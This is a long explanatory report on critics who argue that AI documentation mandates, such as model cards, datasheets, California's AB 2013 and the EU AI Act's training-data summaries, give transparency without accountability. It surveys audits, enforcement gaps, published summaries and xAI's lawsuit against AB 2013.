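# Critics who argue that AI documentation mandates give transparency without accountability

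## What AI documentation mandates are and what accountability adds

AI documentation mandates are laws that require AI developers to produce or publish specified information about a model, its training data or its testing. Some scholars and advocates argue that these documents tell people something about a system but give no one the power to check it, correct it or impose consequences on the company that built it. Defenders answer that no one can hold a developer accountable without information, so publication is a reasonable place to start.

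The best-known mandates, California's AB 2013 and the training-data summary that the EU's AI Act requires, are recent, but the idea of documenting AI in a standard form is older. In 2018 researchers proposed three such documents, all of which a conscientious developer might produce voluntarily.

### Datasheets, model cards and nutrition labels

A datasheet describes what a dataset contains, how its creators made it and how others should use it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where components as simple as capacitors come with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Their seven groups of questions cover motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Creators have to state, for instance, who funded the work, whether the people in the data consented, and for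 which tasks nobody should use the dataset. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and opposed automating the process, because they wanted creators to stop and think while they were still collecting data.

The researchers spent about a year refining the questions, partly with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them through the form. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced questions that asked directly about compliance with regulations with factual questions from which a reader might infer it. That choice is sensible for a voluntary form, but a regulator would probably not have made it.

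A model card is a record of one or two pages that accompanies a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) sets out a template with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Its main innovation was to break test results down by group, since a good average can hide a bad result for some people. In the example card for a smile detector, when the model labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong far more often for older men than for other groups. If a developer cannot describe proprietary training data, the developer need only give basic details, such as how groups are distributed in it.

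*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) proposes a label for datasets, inspired by the Nutrition Facts panel that Congress made compulsory for certain foods in 1990. The label has seven modules, ranging from plain description (file format, licence, percentage of missing cells) through provenance and summary statistics to charts comparing a column with outside data such as the census. Unlike the food panel, it is meant mainly for data specialists choosing what to train a model on.

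Some later critics of documentation mandates helped invent these documents. Kate Crawford, one of the datasheets paper's seven authors, also wrote an influential article with Mike Ananny on the limits of transparency. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, one of the model cards paper's nine authors, later studied how outside audits should work. The original papers also made modest claims. Gebru and colleagues wrote that datasheets "are not intended to serve as verification or proof" of what a dataset contains. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's integrity, and doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading cards, whether deliberate or not. They wanted other tools alongside the cards, including third-party audits.

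The documents still spread, and by early 2020 Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting datasheets in their product teams. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face popularized model cards by adopting them, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed about 32,000 of them. Lawmakers could therefore use established terms. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, at Recital 89 in the European Commission's edition, names model cards and data sheets as "widely adopted documentation practices" and encourages developers of certain open-source components to use them. The binding text goes further. Annex 4 in the same edition, on technical documentation, calls "where relevant" for datasheets describing the training methods and the provenance of the data.

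*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) found that existing templates did not cover a system's whole life while also meeting the Act's requirements, and it provides new ones. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) drew 43 requirements from ethics guidelines, documentation frameworks and model cards, and checked ten actual cards against them. All ten covered the quality of data and results, six included a risk assessment, and none explained how the developer protected the model against outside threats. The sample is small, but earlier studies had singled out five of the cards for praise.

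A mandated document need not be public. Developers who sign up to the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), its code of practice for general-purpose AI, agree to keep model documentation up to date. National authorities can request parts of it through the EU's AI Office when strictly necessary for supervision. Unlike a label on a website, such a document already has a reader with official powers.

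### From information to consequences

Legal scholars sometimes distinguish transparency from disclosure, terms that writers on AI use interchangeably. *Targeted Transparency* (2022) uses "transparency" for the general openness of government and "disclosure" for a specific duty on a private organization to release information it would otherwise keep to itself. Documentation mandates are disclosure in this sense, though almost everyone in the AI debate calls the result transparency. The looser word causes little confusion as long as it refers only to what people can see.

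Accountability requires more than documentation. Someone must have information about what the developer did and be able to judge it. The developer must have a duty to answer questions and defend its conduct, and must face consequences for bad answers or bad conduct.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, gives the standard account from political theory, in which an agent is accountable to a "forum" that can request information from it, discuss the information with it and impose a sanction. Kun's example is Magna Carta (1215), which set up a body of twenty-five barons. Any four of them could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, and if he refused, the barons could use force. A charter that only required the king to publish a yearly account of his conduct would not have made him answerable to them.

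The ability to judge is the step people most easily take for granted. Archon Fung and Stephen Kosack reviewed 16 studies of transparency programs. The Ash Center's *Does Transparency Improve Governance?* reports that the programs were more likely to achieve their goals when citizens could readily understand the information, cared about it and had a clear course of action. Those programs concerned government performance, so the finding may not fully apply to companies, but it suggests that a technically complete document can fail if no reader is able to judge it.

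The political scientist Jonathan Fox has done the most to distinguish the later steps. *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (Fox, 2007) separates "soft" accountability, having to answer for one's conduct, from "hard" accountability, which adds sanctions and compensation. Fox points out that publicity by itself works through shame, and that some institutions are shameless. *Rethinking 'What Counts' as Accountability* (Fox, 2023) revisits the belief that sunshine is the best disinfectant and looks for the missing links between exposure and accountability.

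Kun would not count soft accountability as accountability: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Kun attributes a narrower view to Staffan Lindberg, that the only sanction properly belonging to accountability is the one for refusing to answer or answering badly. A fine for failing to publish a document required by law comes close to meeting Lindberg's test, but it does not address what the developer did to the people affected by its system. From here on, "accountability" is used in the fuller sense, that a developer must answer to someone who can judge its conduct and impose consequences.

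One of the original model cards shows the gap between transparency and accountability. Mitchell and colleagues wrote it for a tool, made by the company Jigsaw, that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. The card shows that the first version performed poorly on several terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", and it rules out fully automated moderation as a use. Suppose a website runs that version with no human moderator and deletes a reader's harmless comment about being gay. The reader can learn from the card that the tool's makers advised against using it this way, which is useful to know. To judge the tool's performance, the reader would have to interpret "pinned AUC", a statistic computed on artificial test sentences. The card gives the reader no right to an answer from Jigsaw or the website, and it brings no penalty or compensation. Jigsaw's team greatly reduced the problem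 in a later version, so developers do sometimes correct faults when no one can force them to, but accountability is needed for the cases where they don't.

### Who can carry out an audit

Most proposals for supplying the missing steps involve audits. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, define an audit as an evaluation of performance against expected behavior, as part of a broader process of accountability. An audit therefore requires a stated expectation to test against and some action afterwards.

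The developer's own staff, a firm the developer hires, or an outsider with no contract, such as a regulator, journalist or academic, can audit an AI system. The names for these kinds of audit are inconsistent. Raji and colleagues follow the convention of older industries, in which a customer carries out or commissions a "second-party" audit, and an independent body that a company engages to examine it is a "third party". Their example is the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook engaged to assess its entry into Myanmar. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) instead classes auditors with a contract with the developer as second parties, and only organizations without one as third parties.

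| Who does the audit | Term in Raji and colleagues | Term in Hartmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | First-party; internal | First-party |
| A firm the developer hires | Third-party by convention, but internal because of the contract | Second-party |
| A regulator | Third-party; external | Third-party |
| A journalist or academic with no contract | External oversight, not conventionally an audit | Third-party |

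Raji and colleagues acknowledge that the terms are muddled and that some people treat "third party" and "external" as synonyms. A Lawfare writer on compliance audits complains that "third-party" is "often misused", and blames misunderstandings about such audits for the downfall of many regulatory systems, citing the failure of Enron's auditors as one example. A company can truthfully announce a third-party audit even if it chose the auditor, paid for the audit and kept control over what the auditor may publish. In this report, a third-party audit is one by any organization outside the developer, whoever chooses and pays it, and an external audit is one by someone who has no contract with the developer.

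### Three positions on documentation mandates

Some people argue that disclosure is enough, or at least a good start, because it gives consumers and investors the information they need to choose well, and companies then behave better to win them. Food labels lend this argument some support. Holland and colleagues cite a survey, taken five years after the American mandate, in which about a third of consumers had stopped buying a food because of what they read on the label. But disclosure works this way only when buyers read it and can go elsewhere, which is true of a hospital choosing between two diagnostic models but not of a job applicant whom a hiring model has rejected.

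Others, chiefly companies, want lawmakers to drop the mandates because of their cost or the threat to trade secrets. Gebru and colleagues, who invented datasheets, concede that they always take time to produce and may expose an organization to legal risk, including the accidental release of proprietary information. Kun, who wants far more accountability than exists now, also grants that disclosure can conflict with intellectual property, privacy and safety.

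The discussion below covers the position between these two, whose supporters want to keep the documents and back them with audits, regulator access or liability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says of the most capable models that "Transparency alone cannot enable well-calibrated trust". It argues that companies should publish more than they do, but also that many details relevant to safety are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. It therefore shares the companies' worry about secrets, but concludes that auditors should see under secure conditions what the public cannot.

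People who hold this middle position disagree about who should do the checking. Brundage and colleagues envisage an industry of private auditors, which developers may pay, with safeguards such as disclosure of financial ties and a search for better ways to fund the work. Hartmann and colleagues regard hired auditors as prone to "audit washing", the use of a weak or controlled audit to suggest that someone has held a system to account. They want researchers, journalists and civil society groups to have access to data and models. Raji and colleagues expect audits to fail unless lawmakers also decide who selects and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, and what must happen after the auditor reports.

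## Why critics say disclosure alone does not create accountability

Much of the critics' case is older than the mandates. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford set it out in *Seeing without Knowing*, which appeared online in 2016 and in print in 2018. They question the common assumption that anyone who can see how an algorithm works can also govern it. They think looking inside a system is sometimes unnecessary and never enough, though they don't oppose openness.

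The case for disclosure rests on the assumption that observing a system gives insight, insight builds into knowledge, and knowledge gives the observer the power to govern. On this view, the more a company reveals, the better outsiders can judge whether its system works as it should. Ananny and Crawford trace the idea to the Enlightenment and to Jeremy Bentham's claim that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave". They also give an early example of visibility working against the people being watched. New York's eighteenth-century "Lantern Laws" required Black, mixed-race and Indigenous slaves to carry lamps if they went out after dark unescorted by a white person, which made them easier to control.

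### Ten ways the reasoning can fail

Ananny and Crawford list ten limitations of transparency, and the most serious ones involve power. Like Jonathan Fox, they argue that exposure often relies on shame, which has little effect on people who aren't vulnerable to it. If a corrupt practice continues after everyone knows about it, the public may just become more cynical. Their example is the data broker industry, which has so far withstood calls for openness. Transparency can also do harm, because vulnerable people sometimes depend on secrecy, as the organizers of the Underground Railroad did when they helped people escape slavery. And it puts a heavy burden on individuals, who have to find the information, interpret it and decide what to do about it, as if they were shoppers in a market where everyone is fully informed.

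Four more limitations concern the information itself. An organization can hide what matters in a mass of trivia, for instance by answering a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper. People also overlook the options between total secrecy and total openness, such as Edward Snowden's choice to give his surveillance files to journalists and let them decide what the public needed to see. Openness may not build trust, since little research confirms that it does. Finally, professionals guard their expertise and decide how much of their work outsiders see. Ananny and Crawford note that drug and tobacco companies have used scientific norms of data sharing to keep producing alternative explanations of what their products do.

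The last three limitations concern understanding. Teachers have long known that children learn more about how a complex system behaves by changing its parts and watching what happens than by only looking at the parts. Some systems are hard even for their makers to understand. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with complete access could not say precisely where the fault lay. Systems also change, so even the full code and training data would show only how a system worked at a particular moment.

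Ananny and Crawford wrote before model cards existed, but several of the limitations they described also apply to the cards. A reader of the smile detector's card learns how often the model fails on older men but not why, and can't experiment with the card to find out. If the developer retrains the model a month later, the figures describe a version that nobody uses any more. A company that buys the detector can ignore the warning without penalty. Some arguments about what cards should contain also rely on the false choice between secrecy and openness, although a developer could easily show an inspector training data that it keeps from competitors.

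The technical limitation is the weakest argument, because engineers who can't explain an error can still measure how often it happens, and a regulator could act on that measurement. The argument from harm can help the critics' opponents. Ananny and Crawford acknowledge that companies use a commercial version of it to protect trade secrets. The points about power and time are much harder to answer.

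Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system instead of inside it, and they count people, institutions and habits as part of the system along with code. In the case of the reader whose harmless comment a website deleted, an investigator would ask how Jigsaw collected the ratings on which it trained the tool, what score the website treated as grounds for deletion, whether it employed moderators, and whether readers could complain. A model card covers the first of these at best. The proposal is a good guide to what an investigator should examine, but it is far from a policy. Ananny and Crawford turn each limitation into a question, such as whether anyone understands a system well enough for a company to deploy it, and call the result a sketch. They don't say who should ask the questions, who would have to answer, or what should happen after a bad answer.

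Most careful defenders of disclosure would agree that it is not enough. Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1*, a statement to a panel of America's National AI Advisory Committee, concedes that minimal information about data sources will not support full accountability, but argues that other kinds of regulation need it. Some defenders do conflate disclosure with accountability. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, which defends California's AB 2013, compares the law to rules that tell people what is in their breakfast cereal, and refers to the public's right to make informed decisions as "that accountability". The critics are therefore correcting a real mistake, but not every supporter of mandates makes it.

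### Documents need readers

Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, meaning people informed enough and willing to question it. One of their examples is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. Its developers made it open-source so that anyone could examine it, but found that very few people bothered with the documentation. They also felt that openness had made people less inclined to contest the results. This was an impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that disclosure itself may lead people to trust a system because they assume someone else has checked it.

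Experts can also struggle to scrutinize a model. The US Congressional Budget Office, which reviewed a simulation model called Pensim2, was well qualified because it used a model of the same type. Kemper and Kolkman think this also made it unlikely to question the whole approach. One of Pensim2's developers told an interviewer that they had "no idea" how some of its parameters had been developed. Companies also replace models so fast that a reviewer may finish work on one after its owner has stopped using it.

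Still, the readers don't have to be members of the general public. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* cites the *Washington Post*'s analysis of C4, a dataset its creators had shared openly. The journalists had the skill and motive to examine training data, but they had to study C4 as a stand-in for the data behind ChatGPT, which they could not see. However, they had C4 itself to work from, and a short public summary would have given them much less to analyze.

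Documents can also support audits and lawsuits. *Democratic Transparency in the Platform Society* accepts Ananny and Crawford's warning that transparency is often problematic in practice, but it also quotes campaigners who argue that without transparency, people can't even know when a company has violated their rights. This is a good reason to keep the documents, though they aren't strictly necessary, since whistleblowers reveal things that no law required a company to publish, and courts can order a company to hand over its records. But a plaintiff needs some grounds for suing before a court will help, and a published document can supply them.

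In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) draw a far more radical conclusion from the shortage of readers, which is that disclosure laws chronically fail. They found several hundred such statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois and surveyed the research on whether such laws work. A disclosure law succeeds only if lawmakers pick the right information, companies assemble it properly, and ordinary people read, understand and use it, and all of that rarely happens. The professors also argue that disclosure drives out better regulation.

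Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) that simpler forms don't solve the problem. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed an improved mortgage form that did well in experiments, but a borrower signing for a loan receives at least fifty forms, too many for anyone to read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would abandon mandates that don't work, and they don't think every such mandate needs a replacement.

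Most critics of AI documentation mandates accept part of this argument but still want to keep the documents, with good reason. Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize standard disclosures meant to help an inexpert person make a choice. A training-data summary might instead help a novelist decide whether to sue, or a regulator decide which company to inspect. Eric Orts, replying to them in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, points out that when a company lies in its financial reports, investors can sue and the government can prosecute. It is also unclear that expert intermediaries can do without mandates, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider claim they can. The journalists who analyzed C4, for example, had no way to make OpenAI show them its data.

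### When disclosure works

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil examined eighteen disclosure policies and found that some were costly failures and others clearly worked. They explain the difference by what they call an action cycle. People must notice the information and act on it, and the company must then notice what they did and respond in a way that serves the law's purpose. The policy fails if any step fails.

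The best example of effective disclosure is restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to display an A, B or C grade in the window since 1997. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) reports that restaurants with high grades gained revenue, those with a C lost it, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. Diners see the grade when they choose where to eat, and can easily go elsewhere. Reports of medical errors have done much less for patients, who often don't plan a hospital stay, can only go where their insurance allows, and mostly take advice from doctors and family.

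The success in Los Angeles depended on inspection as well as disclosure. A government inspector checks each restaurant against a 100-point list before awarding the grade, and Fung and colleagues say the system would not work without those inspections. With model cards, by contrast, developers assess their own models.

Fung, Graham and Weil give six conditions under which disclosure works best. Their book predates AI documentation, so the last column of this table applies their conditions to it and does not report their own findings.

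| Condition | An example from the book | AI documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information is a large part of the problem, and someone can supply it | Countries disagree about whether genetically modified food is a safety problem at all | Largely met for training data, which developers know far more about than outsiders |
| People agree on how to measure improvement | Parents and officials dispute how to measure a school's performance | Often unmet, since people dispute what makes a model fair or safe |
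| The information is simple enough to communicate | Workplace chemical hazards proved too complex | Doubtful for the statistics in a model card |
| Users want to act on it and are able to | Lifelong jaywalkers would ignore figures on injuries | Met for some business customers, but not for a job applicant whom a model rejects |
| The discloser can improve | Factories can cut toxic waste only if substitute materials exist | Often met, as when Jigsaw improved its comment-scoring tool |
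| It is acceptable for some people to end up better protected than others | Congress banned leaded gasoline because labels would have left some children exposed | Unmet for severe harms |

By this test, documentation should help companies that buy AI systems more than it helps the people on whom those companies use them.

Fung and colleagues also want rigorous enforcement, with substantial penalties for failing to report or misreporting. When they wrote, no one systematically audited American factories' reports of toxic pollution, so no one knew how accurate the figures were. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds a similar enforcement gap with nutrition labels on food. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a review of environmental law, is more pessimistic about markets and public pressure. It finds that disclosure policies often fail to change behavior, and that the most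 promising ones give someone a legal means of acting on the information. Fung and colleagues credit pollution reporting with real reductions, so the two accounts conflict on how much publicity can do by itself, but both support backing disclosure with some legal power.

### What a summary leaves out

The arguments so far would apply even to a document that described a model perfectly. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that the documents required by California and the EU tell readers what data a developer used but leave out the most important thing, the developer's reasons for choosing it. Orr argues that people can't contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

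Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use web crawlers to collect pages for training, but outsiders don't know how these programs find new pages or decide which to collect first. Research on crawlers shows that such decisions can favor older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. A summary that says "publicly available web data" would be true whatever the developer decided. Orr argues that more detail about the contents would not fully solve this, because people who document a dataset afterwards tend to turn a series of improvised decisions into a neat story that hides where they could have chosen differently.

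How much a developer's reasons matter depends on the complaint. A photographer who wants to know whether a company copied her pictures mainly needs to know what is in the dataset. Someone who believes a model works badly in Welsh because its developer filtered out Welsh text needs to know about the filter and the reasons for it. Orr is therefore right about bias and about whose interests a dataset serves, but goes too far in saying that knowing the contents alone can't enable meaningful accountability.

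Lawmakers could require developers to give reasons. The original datasheet already includes questions about why a dataset's creators made it and how they collected the data. But developers will probably choose flattering reasons, and readers of the document can't ask follow-up questions. An investigator who can question staff and read the records they made at the time has a better chance of finding out what happened.

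### Disclosure in place of reform

Orr calls the existing summaries "transparency theater", a phrase he takes from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who studies how social media companies moderate posts. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argues that lawmakers concentrate on correcting individual errors, when the important decisions are made earlier, in the design of the system. Douek told Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show* that people had appealed to Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, twenty times as often to restore their own posts as to remove someone else's. There is no reason to think that Facebook wrongly removes posts twenty times as often as it wrongly leaves them up. A right of appeal therefore appears to provide accountability, but it mainly serves people who have a reason to use it.

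The argument applies to AI if a law makes developers describe a finished model but leaves the choices that shaped it inaccessible. A related term, "compliance theater", means meeting the form of a legal duty without serving its purpose. For example, a developer can publish a truthful summary that covers every required heading but is too vague to use.

A more serious charge is that disclosure can prevent scrutiny. Zalnieriute (2021) introduced the term "transparency washing" for this in *"Transparency-Washing" in the Digital Age*, after studying initiatives by IBM, Google and Facebook. Zalnieriute argues that the companies' focus on transparency draws attention away from how much power they have and what they do with it. In a later chapter, *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, Zalnieriute adds that companies can make harmful policies look legitimate by adding a respectable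 procedure, since people judge whether a decision is fair partly by the procedure behind it.

Many critics of documentation mandates could not fully accept this argument. Zalnieriute counts both audits and documentation as procedural fixes, and wants binding obligations, prohibitions, taxes and the break-up of large companies. Douek, by contrast, wants better procedures, aimed at the decisions companies make before any individual case comes up.

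It is also hard to show that disclosure displaces stronger laws. California offers some evidence that it does. In *Is this the Ceiling or the Beginning?*, Bhumika Nebhnani, a public policy student at Georgetown University, describes the state's recent AI laws as a retreat from stricter ones. One example is SB 53, which requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its predecessor, SB 1047, had stricter liability provisions and a "kill switch" requirement, and met a severe backlash. But SB 1047 failed before SB 53 existed, so disclosure did not displace it, and without SB 53 the state might have had neither law. Elon Musk's company xAI has also gone to court to block AB 2013, which suggests it doesn't see that law as useful cover. Companies can use disclosure to avoid stricter rules, but the evidence doesn't show that they usually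 succeed.

### A ceiling or a beginning

Supporters of disclosure often reply that lawmakers have to start somewhere. In *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, calls transparency the most practical and broadly supported foundation for AI regulation. Geist proposes that companies publish their safety policies and their rules for escalating dangerous cases, reveal which works are in their training data, and report each year on government and police demands for users' data. The limitations Ananny and Crawford describe do little to weaken this argument, since Geist presents disclosure as a first step. A published escalation policy would also let critics show when a company's staff had broken its own rules, though they would still need someone with the power to act on the violation.

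Fung and colleagues found that disclosure systems were more likely to weaken over time than to improve. American financial disclosure, which began in the 1930s, did improve greatly, but regulators did not require uniform accounting standards until the 1970s, and many of the improvements followed scandals. Fung and colleagues found that the systems that grew stronger were supported by organized groups of users, benefited at least some of the disclosing companies, and produced information that people could understand. In AI, copyright holders are an obvious candidate for such a group. People rejected by a hiring or lending model are not organized in the same way, and many don't know that a model was involved.

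Nebhnani argues that a disclosure law becomes the limit of regulation, rather than a first step, when it changes neither users' behavior nor regulators' actions. For example, warning people that they are talking to a chatbot may have little effect if they already know and want to continue. For SB 53 to be a first step, California's agencies would have to check developers' risk assessments against independent benchmarks, order more tests where necessary, and take enforcement action over serious failures. David Evan Harris of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy told Nebhnani that how well the law works will depend on whether those agencies are equipped to evaluate the reports they receive.

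## What disclosure laws have produced, and what penalties and liability add

California and the EU now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, so the critics' claim can be tested against real documents. Most leading developers have published something, but it is mostly vague, and in the EU the large companies waited to publish until regulators were about to gain the power to fine them.

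### What the two laws require

Since January 1, 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their own websites. It covers systems released since 2022 that Californians can use, including free ones. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) describes the twelve topics a summary must address, which include the sources or owners of the data, its size (which can be given as a range), whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. There is no standard form. The law doesn't specify an enforcer or a penalty, so the state's Attorney General will probably have to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices.

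Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. Companies must follow the Commission's template, which requires more than AB 2013 does. They have to list public datasets they used and the top 10 percent of the web domains they crawled. But Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that nobody was sure how to calculate that 10 percent.

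The EU duty began in August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 for older ones. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to August 24. They went to more than thirty companies, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (2026). Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency. The second group went particularly to companies that had not published summaries or had stayed out of voluntary talks with the Office. A request for information obliges a company to answer the regulator, but it is not a finding that the company broke the law.

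### What companies have published

OpenAI's California summary is short and covers its systems as a group. It lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which a model generated. Orr points out that copyright holders can't learn from it whether OpenAI used their work. Google's statement is about as brief and covers services from Search to YouTube. Anthropic wrote the most detailed of the three and tried to address every topic in the law.

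Orr also cites Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. In December 2025 it found that training data was still among the most opaque aspects of AI, especially how companies acquire the data and what its characteristics are. AB 2013 took effect a month later, so the finding provides a baseline for judging the law but doesn't show that it failed.

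The EU summaries are easier to compare because they share a template. In March 2026, seven months after the duty began, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found no summaries from the leading developers (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026). Of the five they reviewed from other teams, only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. Two of the three work at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, which has graded summaries since. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that many more companies had published summaries by the first week of enforcement, but they mostly earned a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. None named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which of its many dated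 versions.

AIAL's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries. It lists another 46 models that appear to need one, though that count is preliminary and a related model's summary may cover some of them. Small developers still get the best grades. The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus has an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while every OpenAI model graded so far, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, has a C+ and a D+. The grades reflect AIAL's own view of what the Act requires, and a court might accept less. Still, Apertus's grades make it hard to argue that a good summary is too difficult for a large company to write.

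### When the law asks for too little

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, by Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues at Stanford, sorts these problems into three gaps. A law may require too little information to meet its goal (the specification gap), what companies publish may go unchecked (the enforcement gap), or the information may change nothing (the impact gap).

Shen and colleagues explain the specification gap by distinguishing several levels of disclosure, from descriptions of the data to the data itself. The last column applies these levels to the case of a novelist who wants to know whether a company trained its chatbot on her book.

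| Level of disclosure | What the developer provides | What the novelist learns |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset information | A description of sources, size, contents and processing | The data includes some copyrighted work |
| Supply-chain information | An account of how it got the data, from whom and under what licence | It bought or licensed some books, perhaps from her publisher |
| Membership access | A yes-or-no answer about a particular document | Her book is in the data, or it isn't, according to the developer |
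| Subset access | A sample of the data | Very little, unless the sample happens to include her book |
| Full data access | The whole dataset | She, or an expert she hires, can search for the book |

California's AB 2013 requires developers only to describe their training data. A writer who wants to know whether Google used her book can read in its summary that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Google could truthfully write that whether or not it had. A summary that named a public collection of books would help her more, because she could search the collection.

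A membership query would answer her question directly, but according to Shen and colleagues, no current policy requires developers to offer one. She would also have to take the developer's word for the answer. She could ask the chatbot to recite her first chapter, but a failure would prove little, since a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it. Success would not settle the matter either, because the model might have picked up the passage from reviews that quoted it. Researchers have also shown that models can sometimes produce a passage word for word by combining fragments, even when no exact stretch of it was in the training data.

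A developer that searched its data only for exact matches could also honestly answer "no" to the query after training on a translation or a slightly altered copy. Anyone checking the answer would need access to the data and would first have to decide what counts as a match. Publishers could hide unique strings of text in future editions and later test models for them, but this would not help with books already in circulation. Cryptographers are working on ways for a developer to commit to a dataset before training and then prove that it used nothing else, but these methods also depend on exact matches.

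California's legislators hoped that AB 2013 would help reduce bias, but more detail about training data would not be enough to tell whether a model is biased. A developer can correct for unrepresentative data during training, or build a biased model from representative data, so checking for bias requires testing the model itself.

AB 2013 is weak partly because legislators softened it to get it passed. Early versions required "a description" of the data. After companies objected that the bill was unworkable and put trade secrets at risk, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" and allowed general ranges for the amount of data.

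### xAI's lawsuit

Those concessions did not satisfy xAI, which sued on December 29, 2025. The company argues that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". He concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech, which governments can regulate more easily than political speech.

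xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on November 18. It had not published a decision by November 28. The appeal only concerns whether xAI should get temporary relief, so even a win for California would leave the constitutional questions open. For now the law remains in force.

xAI also says the law doesn't make clear how the summaries would help consumers, so the real beneficiaries would be its competitors. That is close to the critics' own complaint about specification, though xAI concludes that the law should go. California's lawyers reply that AB 2013 calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified any particular secret it would have to reveal. The state is therefore defending the law by pointing to the very feature that makes it unhelpful to the novelist. A law requiring more detail would be more useful to her, but companies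 would have a better case against it.

Courts apply a fairly lenient test to some laws that require businesses to disclose facts, and xAI wants the appeals court to limit that test to fewer situations. The Institute for Law & AI warns that accepting xAI's reasoning would also cast doubt on other states' AI transparency laws and on common disclosure rules in finance.

### When nobody checks

People who support AI documentation often compare it to nutrition labels, but enforcement of American food labels has been poor. Shen and colleagues draw on work by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested a random sample of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which both oversee food labels, later stopped randomly sampling them. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions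 over misleading labels. Consumers can't sue under the federal labeling laws, although competitors can sometimes sue over deceptive claims, as the juice company POM Wonderful did against Coca-Cola over a pomegranate drink.

This evidence shows that a familiar label can stay in use for years with little checking. It can't show how accurate labels are today, because the vitamin figure is more than thirty years old and injunctions are only one of the FDA's tools. Training-data summaries are harder to check than food labels. Anyone can send a carton of juice to a laboratory, but an outsider with access to a chatbot can't test most of what its developer wrote about the training data. Maynard notes in *EU AI Act training transparency* that nobody audits the EU summaries, and that the template has companies report whether they used a type of source but not how much of it they used.

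California and the EU can impose very different penalties on a company that ignores its documentation duty. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, civil penalties run up to $2,500 per violation. A developer with ten undocumented models would owe at most $25,000 if a court counted each missing summary as one violation, but could owe far more if the court counted every affected customer. Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The Commission can also impose these fines for misleading answers to the AI Office's requests for information.

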